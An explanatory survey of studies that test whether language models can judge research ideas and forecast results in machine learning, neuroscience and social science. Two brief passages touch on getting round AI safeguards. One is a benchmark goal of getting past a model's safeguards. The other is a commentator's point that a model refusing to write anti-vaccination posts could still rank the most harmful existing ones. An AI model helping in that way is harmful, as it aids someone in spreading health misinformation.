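For *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Each paper had at least 20 citations. They kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning, then fitted a straight line to each paper's citation count over time. They ranked the papers by the slope of this line, which they call citation velocity, and treated that ranking as the correct answer.

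A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, without the results, and a judge model chose between two ideas at a time. The team turned these choices into a ranking with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If a paper's rating is *d* points above its opponent's, the system expects it to win with probability

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

After each comparison, the paper's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is a constant. With *K* = 32, a common value, a win against an equally rated paper adds 16 points, and a win against a paper rated 200 points higher adds 24. The model's score is the correlation between the final ranking and the ranking by citation velocity.

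Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, both when prompted to choose which project to pursue and when prompted to predict citation velocity. Longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. Gemini scored 0.525 when it read each paper's full introduction and methods, but these sections often discuss the results. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that the models did not have superhuman research taste, but did not claim that they were worse than people, because no people had taken the test.

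The test is also too small to detect modest skill. With 38 papers, a random ranking would have a correlation between about −0.32 and 0.32 in 95% of tests. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that a paper's citation velocity partly measures its authors' prestige or access to computing power. They also note that the test used only published papers whose experiments had succeeded, so it can't show whether a model recognizes an idea that will fail.

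A reader suggested having models propose research topics and comparing those topics with the papers published over the following months. The team liked the idea but replied that it assumes actual research trends are the best standard for judging the proposals.

### Comparing proposals with the next year's papers

*IdeaTaste* compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by six language models with 11,566 papers released between January and August 2026. The models worked as agents that could search the literature up to the end of 2025 before writing a proposal. That literature covered four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which predict how an environment will change.

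Their first measure, citation matching, compares reference lists. The similarity of two lists is the number of papers on both divided by the number on at least one. If a proposal cites 15 papers, a published paper cites 20, and five appear on both lists, the similarity is 5/30, or 17%. The researchers found the closest published paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each published paper. They averaged the similarities in each direction, then took the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low. A model can't score well by writing hundreds of proposals on one popular topic, because most published papers would have no close match.

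To match ideas, a language model summarized each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A judge model compared each published paper with the five most similar proposals and marked each heading under which at least one proposal agreed with the paper. Each heading had a weight of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of published papers that agree with another published paper under that heading, so rarer agreements counted for more. Among papers on machine-learning systems, 28% shared a problem with another paper and 4% shared an approach, so the weights for those headings were 1.8 and 4.6.

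Two other measures show how much the proposals repeat one another. Citation diversity is the number of different papers the proposals cite, divided by their total number of citations, with a penalty for proposals that cite too few. Idea diversity is the weighted share of a proposal's content that no similar proposal contains.

The researchers also scored the 2026 papers against one another to set a human baseline. On average, the models reached 26% of that baseline for citation matching and 18% for idea matching. With assigned topics, four of the six models produced citations up to three times as diverse as people's, but no model's ideas were as diverse as people's.

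People had an advantage in this comparison. Most groups of proposals contained 300, while a published paper in machine-learning systems had more than 5,000 others that might match it. But two models' scores rose only slightly when the researchers gave them as many proposals as there were papers. People writing 2026 papers could also read other work from 2026, which the agents could not. The six models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and none of the strongest available, so the results may understate what current models can do.

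### Why approaches are harder to match than directions

The scores under separate headings show where the models fell behind. This table covers machine-learning systems, with agents that had an assigned topic.

| 2026 papers with a match (%) | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among other 2026 papers | 28.3 | 42.6 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Among Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 10.0 | 20.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
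| Among DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

An approach is more specific than a problem, so even people rarely chose the same one. But the models also fell further behind the human level on approaches, so specificity doesn't explain the whole gap. Llama reached 35% of the human level on problems and 22% on approaches, and DeepSeek reached 6% and 2.5%. One likely reason is that researchers often state their field's open problems in papers, while choosing an approach requires a guess about what will work.

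For example, some language models contain many specialized parts, called experts, but a small device can keep only a few of them in fast memory, and loading the others is slow. In one 2026 paper, researchers retrained the component that selects experts to reuse recent ones. A proposal by Qwen3.8-27B addressed the same problem but left the model unchanged and used the topic of the prompt to predict which experts to load. Another proposal by Qwen3.8-27B matched the published approach.

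A model can cover most of a field's topics and still miss many of its ideas. In automated research, DeepSeek agents that could read one another's proposals covered more than 90% of the field's work when the researchers counted tasks and methods separately, but only about half when they counted combinations of the two. Reading one another's proposals hardly improved how well the agents' ideas matched the field's. Models also favor certain kinds of contribution. At least 99% of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's proposals were for new methods, while people also wrote analyses and built datasets. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) likewise reports that model ideas cluster around a few patterns, while human papers are more varied.

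### How specific does a forecast have to be?

Models score much higher when vaguer forecasts can count as correct. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models recent papers on a machine-learning topic and asked for five ideas. A judge model then looked for matching papers from about the next four months. The test covered 52 topics at 12 monthly cutoffs, or 624 cases.

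With a short summary of the recent literature, GPT-4.1 had at least one idea that matched a paper in 76% of cases, and the small open model Qwen2.5-14B had one in 95%. These figures are high partly because each model had five attempts. Only 30% of GPT-4.1's ideas and 55% of Qwen's matched a paper. If each of five ideas has an independent 30% chance of matching, at least one will match in 83% of cases (1 − 0.7⁵).

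Qwen's ideas were also broader. A model that had not seen the later papers gave them 6.5 out of 12 for generality, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4.1's. Across all the ideas rated this way, 41% of the broadest group matched a paper, compared with 21% of the most specific group. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen's lead came from breadth. In an earlier study by the same team, eight annotators agreed on what counted as a match only slightly more than chance would predict.

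*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how much help a model needs to work out the core idea of a recent paper at a fixed level of detail. The model writes multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, with access to the paper, then picks the answer. That answer counts as −log₂ *p* bits of help, where *p* is the probability the first model assigned to it, so an answer with a probability of 1/8 counts as 3 bits.

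If encoding the answers takes *K* bits in total, the product of their probabilities is 2^(−*K*). A model that sampled its own answers with those probabilities would give the same answers with probability 2^(−*K*), so its chance of producing the idea without help is at least that high.

On 87 papers from May to September 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits, and the open model GLM 5.3 needed 102.4. At 70 bits, a model's chance of producing the idea is at least about one in 10²¹, and could be much higher because other series of answers can lead to the same idea. Wen and colleagues caution that a model can have good ideas even if it is very unlikely to produce the one in a particular paper.

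### Choosing a direction and planning the next experiments

Research teams often have to choose between known options instead of inventing new ones. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 such decisions, built from AI papers available in late 2025, and compared the models' answers with later developments. In some tasks, the model predicted which direction would gain momentum or identified the main bottleneck in an area. In others, it ranked projects for a team or chose where to submit a paper.

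Four models, including GPT-5.2, scored between 0.59 and 0.63 out of 1 for agreement with later developments. Turning them into research agents that could search the papers raised this score by only about 0.02 on average, and raised a separate score for how persuasive reviewers would find the answers by about 0.05. One agent found relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. It ranked a type of evaluation last because the tools for it were immature, although later work suggested that this gap was the top priority. When Tian and colleagues added a check between collecting evidence and deciding, agreement with later developments rose by 0.028.

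In an August 2026 test, researchers showed seven models only the main finding from each of four recent AI safety papers and asked them to propose up to 64 follow-up experiments per attempt. Between them, the models proposed all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. The five they missed all concerned inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly request bad behavior during training so that the model won't show it without the request.

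However, some of the models' other proposals for that paper seemed reasonable. One was to ask a tester who had not seen the training data to look for the cues that triggered the model's bad behavior. This proposal earned no credit because the paper did not include such a test.

### Are citations and later papers good standards?

Mahajan and colleagues chose citation velocity partly because it favors improvements that many researchers can adopt quickly. But a method that runs on one computer and comes with free code will probably gain citations faster than an equally good method that needs a data center. A paper on a fashionable topic also has more potential readers. Employers and funders use citation counts too, as Koltun and Hafner (2021) point out in *A Measure of Research Taste*, so researchers have a reason to choose topics that others will cite. A model could predict citations well by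 learning these patterns without recognizing which ideas are good.

Matching later papers is also a weak test of an idea's value because a team adds little by funding an idea that other groups will publish within a few months anyway. The most valuable proposal may be one that nobody else would have thought of, which a perfect forecaster of the field would never suggest. *IdeaTaste* acknowledges that a close match doesn't prove an idea is good. Of the six models it tested, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating from expert reviewers, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and scored 46.9, close to the 49.5 for published papers. The reviewers read only 16 proposals per model, but their ratings give no evidence that models that match more human ideas produce better ones.

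The same reviews provide some evidence for the opposite view. Eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 published papers without being told which were which. For expected success, proposals that matched a published paper scored 15 points lower than the published papers, and proposals without a match scored 26 points lower. This suggests that the unmatched proposals were mostly weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. But the reviewers saw abstracts, and a published paper's abstract usually reports results. They also identified the proposals as AI-generated 86% of the time and may have marked them down for it.

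The main argument for these standards is that the data are plentiful and need no expert panel. *Proof of Time*, a benchmark that uses later citations, awards and changes in researchers' agendas, makes this argument. Baig and colleagues needed ten researchers and hours of discussion to produce 92 usable pairs, while there are enough citation records to train a model. Testers can also move the cutoff forward each year and use papers that no existing model has seen. However, the labels are all biased toward fashionable work, and more data can't correct that.

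## Can models predict which machine-learning experiments will work?

Most machine-learning experiments produce a benchmark score, often within days, so researchers can check a judge model's predictions without waiting for citations. If the model could predict which ideas would score best, a team could skip testing the others.

### Two published ideas, one goal

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built the first benchmark for predicting which machine-learning experiments will work. Each question gives a research goal, such as getting past a language model's safeguards, and describes two methods without their results. The judge predicts which method will do better on a set of benchmarks. They took the methods and results from conference papers, making 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. The test pairs came from papers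 published after the training cutoff of the model being tested, so it could not have read the results. People also checked the test pairs for errors, such as counting a higher score as better on a measure where lower is better.

The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on the 6,000 pairs and combined it with an agent that searches for related papers. This system picked the winner 77% of the time. Models without the extra training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing even with the same search agent, so the system's skill seems to come mainly from the training pairs. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

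Wen, Si and colleagues also recruited 25 human experts to judge pairs in natural language processing. The experts were right 48.9% of the time and the system 64.4%. Those percentages could come from as few as 45 pairs, with 22 and 29 correct. Guessing on 45 pairs would score up to about 64% in 95% of tests, so a sample that small would be weak evidence of how far the system is ahead of people. The system's 77% score on the full test is too high to be explained by luck.

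The system's accuracy could, however, come from a shortcut, such as always choosing the more complicated method. To find possible shortcuts, the researchers repeatedly showed a language model a few ideas the system had preferred and a few it had rejected, and asked how the two groups differed. After filtering, they had 289 candidates. For each one, they split the test pairs by whether the shortcut favored the true winner. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when the shortcut favored the winner and 68.5% when it did not. The system had not relied entirely on any one shortcut, but the drop suggests that some of them helped. The 34 most concerning shortcuts included preferences for more complex and more specialized ideas.

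The most realistic test used 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for the execution study by Si and colleagues. About half the ideas came from people and half from a model. The system compared each idea with an existing method and, excluding ties, was right on 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%). Guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

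### Published pairs favor successes

Researchers usually publish a new method because it beat the older ones, so a judge that can tell which method in a published comparison is the paper's own can usually pick the winner. Suppose new ideas beat the existing method in 20% of a lab's experiments, but in 90% of the comparisons it publishes. A judge that always picks the new idea will score 90% on the published comparisons and 20% on all the lab's experiments.

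Wen, Si and colleagues report that their system does not share people's bias toward recent ideas. Still, this problem could partly explain its lower score on unpublished ideas, where nobody had filtered out the failures.

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programs rather than published papers. AI agents had written the 895 programs while working on 26 machine-learning tasks, and the set included rough intermediate attempts as well as good solutions. Pairing programs written for the same task gave 18,438 comparisons. Without extra training, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. A rule that always chose the more complex program scored 50.8%.

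In a test on the full set of pairs, the judge scored 56.7% when it saw only the task and the code. Adding a written description of the data raised this to 61.3%, while adding a description of unrelated data made almost no difference, so the judge was matching programs to data at least some of the time. It did much worse at ranking a longer list, where its top choice was the best program only 31.1% of the time and the Spearman correlation between its ranking and the true one was about 0.23.

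### What past results add

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested whether a language model can use the kind of experience a researcher gains from months of seeing changes to one system succeed or fail. Wang, Liu and colleagues use "research world model" to mean a model that predicts the effect of a proposed change before anyone tries it.

The researchers assembled 2,653 experiments in nine settings, which together took 171,862 hours on H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. In six settings, the experiments changed how a small language model learned from text. Two other settings involved further training in math or coding, and the last involved running a finished model faster. Each setting has a reference system, and each experiment changes something about it, such as the learning rate or the mix of training data. An experiment's gain is its improvement over the reference.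 All the experiments were the researchers' own, so a model is unlikely to have seen the results in its training data.

In the main test, Claude Opus 5 predicted the gains from unseen changes in five of the settings. It did this once with no past results and once with a prompt containing records of earlier experiments from the same setting, each describing a change and its measured gain. The model received no further training. For comparison, a nearest-neighbor method looked up the most similar past changes and predicted the median of their gains.

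| Correlation between predicted and actual ranking | Past results supplied | No past results | Nearest neighbors | Opus 5 with past results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Further training in math | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Further training in coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
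| Running a model faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

Past results improved the ranking in every setting, even in coding, where only 34 were available. The nearest-neighbor method used the same records but was less accurate than Opus 5 each time, so Opus 5 was doing more than copying the closest match.

Extra reasoning helped much less than past results did. On OLMo3-100M, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while providing past results at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. Switching models did not make up for missing past results either. Among 13 models, the worst with past results scored 0.64, and the best without them scored 0.62.

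A likely explanation is that the model lacks facts about the particular system. For example, whether a higher learning rate will help depends on how well the current one is tuned. More reasoning may not reveal this, but the results of three earlier runs at higher rates might. Reasoning did help somewhat in the study by Zheng and colleagues, where the judge scored 61.3% when it reasoned before answering and 55.9% when it answered immediately.

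### When a similar case misleads

Past results are harder to use when they come from a different system. Wang and colleagues tested this with five of the settings in which language models learn from text. They treated each setting in turn as new and gave 244 records from the other four to Opus 5, after removing the changes it had to predict and close copies of them. The average correlation rose from 0.63 without the records to 0.73 with them, although in two of the five settings the improvement could be due to chance. The nearest-neighbor method averaged 0.36.

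One case shows how copying similar results can fail. A proposed experiment would use a variant of Muon, a recent optimizer, in Nanochat, a small language model. An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters at each step of training. The researchers measured the result in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of test text using the model's predictions. A positive gain means fewer bits, which is better.

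The nearest-neighbor method predicted a gain of 0.018 because most similar changes in the other settings had helped. But Nanochat's reference system already used Muon, so the experiment would modify its existing optimizer, while a similar-sounding change elsewhere might replace a different one. The actual result was a loss of 0.036. Opus 5, given a description of the reference system but no past results, predicted a loss of 0.035.

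The nearest-neighbor method was off by 0.054 and got the direction wrong. Across all the Nanochat experiments, its predicted ranking had a correlation of −0.17 with the real one. Opus 5 scored 0.57 without records and 0.71 with records from the other settings, so it apparently learned from those records without assuming that a change would have the same effect in every setting.

### Models often overlook the data

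Models are not as good at noticing that the best choice depends on the data. *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 questions about training small neural networks. Each describes an artificial dataset, such as points along two interleaved spirals, and three training recipes. The judge is asked to pick the recipe that will end with the lowest loss, a measure of error, on test data. Since the datasets are artificial, a model can't recall the answer from a published paper.

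The researchers trained each network ten times from different random starting points. They kept a question only if every run of the winning recipe beat every run of the other two. This makes the answers reliable, but it excludes the close comparisons that researchers often face.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.4% and Opus 5 scored 76.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Ten machine-learning researchers each answered 50 of the questions. They averaged 51%, and the best scored 66%.

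The leading models did best when only the optimizer differed, answering 85% to 87% of those questions correctly. These questions can often be answered with the rule of thumb that, in a short training run, the optimizer that moves the parameters furthest without becoming unstable tends to win. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, for example, Adam can move a parameter by about 1, while Adagrad can move it by only about 0.06. A simple statistical model that used 87 features of each question, including learning rates, scored 74.2% overall, so rules like this may be enough for much of the task.

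When only the network's architecture differed, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58%, Opus 5 61% and the newer GPT-6 Astra 38%. The best human got about 64% right but answered only 22 of these questions, too few to show a difference from the better models. Ren and colleagues describe models as worse than people in some cases because of that person's score.

A separate test used 52 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair compared the same three recipes, but on different datasets, chosen so that a different recipe won each time. A judge that ignored the dataset would give the same answer twice and could get at most half the questions right. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, scored between 46% and 50%. They changed their answer in only 6% to 23% of the pairs.

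As in the study of past results, more reasoning made little difference. But here ten worked examples did not help either: Opus 5 scored 70% with or without them. The examples may have been less useful because there were far fewer of them and they did not describe earlier changes to the same system. General principles helped a weaker model more than they helped Opus 5. Ren and colleagues had Opus 5 answer new questions and write down the principles it used, then tracked which ones led to correct answers. With up to 20 of these principles in its prompt, GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 67.6% on a 50-question test. Opus 5 did not consistently improve, probably because it already knew most of them.

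### Choosing three experiments out of sixteen

A team with a limited budget mainly needs the best few ideas, and a ranking that is good overall can still put them too low. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the proposed changes into random groups of 16 and had each method choose three to run. They measured regret, the gain from the best change in the group minus the gain from the best of the three chosen. Regret is zero if the three include the best change, which happens 19% of the time when they are chosen at random.

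| Average regret | Random choice | Opus 5, no past results | Nearest neighbors | Opus 5 with past results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M (bits per byte) | 0.0132 | 0.0028 | 0.0018 | 0.0007 |
| Diffusion model (bits per byte) | 0.0109 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 | 0.0005 |
| Math (percentage points) | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Coding (percentage points) | 4.16 | 2.20 | 2.12 | 0.83 |
| Speed (tokens per second) | 4.31 | 3.60 | 1.62 | 2.53 |

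Giving Opus 5 past results reduced its regret by an average of 58% across the five settings. In the first two settings, however, most of its improvement over a random choice came from what it already knew. On OLMo3-100M, Opus 5 had 79% less regret than a random choice even without past results.

The speed experiments show why a team should test a model on the kind of choice the team has to make. When given past results, Opus 5 ranked these changes much better than the nearest-neighbor method did (0.88 against 0.62), but it had higher regret because it was worse at finding the top of the list.

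Some of the differences are also small compared with the randomness of training. The unchanged math system's score had a standard deviation of 0.59 percentage points when it was retrained 21 times, while past results reduced regret in that setting by only 0.19 points. On OLMo3-100M, past results reduced regret by 0.0021 bits per byte, while repeated runs of the reference had a standard deviation of 0.0054. Improvements this small may add up over many decisions, but a team would struggle to notice one in a single decision. The "best" change in a group may also have scored highest partly by luck.

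Records from other settings also helped, reducing average regret by 52% across the five settings in the transfer test, although they did not help on Marin, another small language model. In a longer simulation on OLMo3-100M, each method chose three experiments in each of eight rounds, with 16 new candidates per round. Starting with records from the same setting increased the best gain found by 15.8%, and records from other settings increased it by 11.6%.

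The predictions are cheap. Having Opus 5 score 16 proposals costs about $6.30, while a typical experiment in the study costs about $127 in computing. Running all 16 would cost about $2,030, compared with about $390 for scoring them and running three. The past results came from 480 experiments on OLMo3-100M, which took about $26,000 of computing at the same hourly price. A team would be unlikely to run these just to improve its predictions, but it may already have results from earlier work. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of experiments that did not improve anything, which published papers often leave out.

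### Why exact scores are harder to predict

A ranking shows which option is better but not by how much, so it can't show whether an improvement is worth the resources it takes. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict actual scores. They collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from 1,519 papers. For each result, the forecasting model read a description of the benchmark and how the original researchers had used it, then predicted the score from 0 to 100. The description left out the benchmark's name and any results.

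GPT-5's predictions were off by about 15 points on average. Always predicting the average score would have produced an error of 21 to 23 points, so GPT-5 had some skill, but its error is too large for many decisions. Seven PhD students made 20 predictions each and were off by 19.6 points on average. GPT-5 did better on the same questions.

GPT-5 was more successful at predicting which of two parts of a benchmark would be harder when everything else about the test was the same. It did this much better than chance, especially when the real scores were far apart. Ranking can be easier because errors that affect both predictions cancel out. Suppose the true scores are *y*₁ and *y*₂. The forecaster overestimates both by *b* and also makes separate errors of *e*₁ and *e*₂. The difference between the two predictions is

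(*y*₁ + *b* + *e*₁) − (*y*₂ + *b* + *e*₂) = (*y*₁ − *y*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂).

The error *b* that two predictions share cancels out when they are compared. If the true scores are 70 and 60 and the predictions are 84 and 76, the predictions are off by 14 and 16 points but in the right order. Small errors can still reverse the order when the true scores are close. If the true scores are 66 and 63 and the predictions are 64 and 65, each prediction is off by only 2 points, but they are in the wrong order.

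The ranking can improve while the average error gets worse. In one of the transfer tests by Wang and colleagues, on the slightly larger OLMo3-190M, records from other settings improved the ranking from 0.72 to 0.78 but increased the average error from 0.0079 to 0.0086 bits per byte.

Park and colleagues examined GPT-5's 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy scores. In 34% of them, GPT-5 predicted a score too close to random guessing. In another 32%, it underestimated how errors build up over several steps. For example, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten independent steps correctly only about 60% of the time.

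GPT-5's skill doesn't seem to come from having seen the results in training. Its average error was 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 on results from 2025, which appeared after its training cutoff. Web search carried a bigger risk of exposing the answers. When Park and colleagues let GPT-5 use its built-in search, about 70% of the papers containing the answers became identifiable. They switched to a search tool that excluded those papers, and the average error fell only from 14.7 to 14.0 points.

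They also had GPT-5 predict 79 results from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Its average error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, about the same as before. However, all the descriptions came from finished papers. A team still planning its benchmark might not have settled details that affect the forecast, such as the number of answer options. When the researchers changed that number from 2 to 20 in 50 of the descriptions, the predicted score fell by an average of 15.6 points.

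## Can models predict results in the behavioral and life sciences?

Studies of people, animals and cells often take months, so an accurate forecast of their results could save more time than a forecast of a benchmark score. The forecaster also has less evidence to work from. Wang and colleagues improved a model's predictions by supplying hundreds of earlier results from the same machine-learning system. A psychologist testing a new message or a chemist trying a new reaction may have no such records and must rely on the published literature and general knowledge.

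### Telling a real abstract from an altered one

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) presents BrainBench, the best-known test of this kind. It uses abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or replacing "decreases" with "increases" throughout. They left the background and methods unchanged and kept the new version coherent. Test-takers saw both versions and had to pick the real one.

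The models did not answer in words. A language model gives a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, based on the text before it. From these probabilities, Luo and colleagues calculated each version's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is for the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th token and *t* is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 1/4, it is 4. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

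A small difference in perplexity can determine the model's choice. Suppose two versions of a 200-token abstract differ only in one word, and the model gives "increases" a probability of 0.6 and "decreases" a probability of 0.2. If all the other probabilities are the same, the version with "decreases" has a perplexity 3^(1/200) times as high, or about half a percent higher, so "increases" counts as the model's choice.

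On 200 pairs, 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Every model beat the human average. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the question raised the human score to 66.2%. The models, which included Meta's Llama 2 and Galactica, were already old at the time, and those with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

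### Was it memory, and was it prediction?

The BrainBench abstracts were public, so they might have been in the models' training data. Luo and colleagues first looked for passages that an ordinary compression program can't shorten much but that have low perplexity for the model, a sign of memorization. The Gettysburg Address showed this sign, but the abstracts did not. However, the check failed to distinguish articles known to be in a model's training data from articles known not to be, so it probably can't detect a paper that appeared only once in the training data.

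Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the early ones were more likely to have an earlier draft online. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and everything in the test, and it still beat the experts.

Contamination therefore probably doesn't explain the result, but picking the real abstract is still easier than forecasting a new study. Researchers write an abstract's background after they know the result, so the background can hint at it. For example, an abstract reporting that a drug impaired memory in mice may open with earlier reports of the drug's side effects, while one reporting improved memory might open with its promise as a treatment. A reader could infer the result from this opening without knowing much about the brain. The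 altered versions kept the original background, so this clue always favored the real abstract, and a team planning a new study wouldn't have it.

The models did much worse when Luo and colleagues showed them only the sentences containing the result, which means the models were not just detecting awkward editing in those sentences. The drop does not show whether the models used the methods, as a forecaster would, or the hints in the background.

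*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench. These models process the conclusion before the method, so their scores can't come from predicting the outcome from the design. The test seems to measure how well the parts of an abstract fit together.

BrainBench also gives the test-taker two possible results, while researchers planning a study have to think of the possibilities themselves. Luo and colleagues see a next step in which a model would generate a range of possible results and judge how likely each is.

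The models might still be useful alongside people, because the two tend to make different errors. The same pairs tended to be hard for different models (a correlation of 0.75), but these were mostly not the pairs that people found hard (0.15). The 0.15 is probably too low, because only about five people judged each pair, which makes their average noisy. Luo and colleagues report that combining human and model judgments does better than either alone. The follow-up study *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* used 100 other pairs, which GPT-4 had altered, because the models' lead over people was smaller on those pairs and people might have had little to add if it were larger.

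### Simulating the people in an experiment

Social scientists have tried a different method, using a model to simulate the participants. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. Preregistered means that the original researchers filed their plans in advance. Together, the experiments measured 469 effects on 119,330 people.

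For each experiment, GPT-4 received a description of a person, the text that participants in one condition had read, and the question they had answered. It then predicted that person's answer. The researchers repeated this for a representative sample in every condition and compared the average answers. If simulated people who read a message about a policy rate the policy 4.6 out of 7 on average, and those who did not read the message rate it 4.2, the predicted effect of the message is 0.4 points.

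*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on a slightly different version of this archive, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and measured effects. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90, so the model was not simply recalling results. Human forecasters did no better than the model. The final paper also reported high correlations for unpublished studies and for models that anyone can download.

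The method's correlations were lower for the 606 effects in 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions at once. These correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. According to the review *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the working paper also found low correlations for field experiments, which take place in everyday settings, and for differences in how demographic groups responded.

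### The right order but the wrong size

The predicted effects correlated highly with the real ones but were systematically too large, at about twice the real size, as the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary on the study. An invented example with four messages to encourage vaccination shows how both can be true.

| Increase in vaccination (percentage points) | Measured | Forecast | Error of the forecast | Error of predicting zero |
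|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Message B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Message C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Message D | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation between the forecasts and the measurements is 1, because correlation ignores scale. But each forecast is double the measured effect, so its error is as large as if it had predicted that the message would have no effect.

The scale doesn't matter to a health department that has already decided to send one message and only wants to pick the best one. But Bickley notes that even if a model refuses to write anti-vaccination posts, it could still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set.

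The scale of predicted effects matters to a team deciding how many participants to recruit, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Suppose a message shifts opinion by 0.2 standard deviations, but a simulation predicts 0.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 98 people in each of two groups. To have the same chance of detecting the real effect, it needs about 392 per group. With only 98 per group, its chance of detecting the real effect is about 29%, and it may well conclude that the message does nothing.

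The model probably inflates some effects more than others, so dividing every forecast by the same number would not correct them all. Estimating the inflation requires a collection of similar experiments with known results.

One possible cause is that simulated people are too alike. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents in opinion surveys exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. If everyone in a simulated group reacts the same way, a message that persuades a few real people might persuade almost all the simulated ones.

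Making simulated answers more realistic doesn't necessarily make predictions more accurate. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) compared three models' simulations with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The simulated answers' resemblance to real ones was only weakly related to their accuracy in predicting the effects. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers could make the predictions worse. Li found the same pattern in two more experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries.

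An effect is a difference between two averages. If the predictions of both averages are off by the same amount, the errors cancel out, but small errors that differ between them can reverse the predicted direction of the effect. The same is true of predictions of two benchmark scores.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments and found that the simulated answers became more accurate, even for studies the models had not seen. This finding is about answers, so a team that wants to forecast effects would have to check the accuracy of those forecasts separately.

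Interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, are harder to predict than main effects. For example, a message might persuade young people but not old ones. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI replace human subjects?*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the 618 main effects but only 47% of the 138 interactions. Models differed in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), where the task was to rate the accuracy of political headlines. Some reproduced both the direction of the effects and the pattern of interactions, while others exaggerated or distorted the effect sizes.

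### Forecasts made from the plan alone

Field experiments take place in everyday settings, which add influences that a survey leaves out. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with weaker results on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. If most of the experiments found the effect the researchers hoped for, always predicting success might have scored almost as well.

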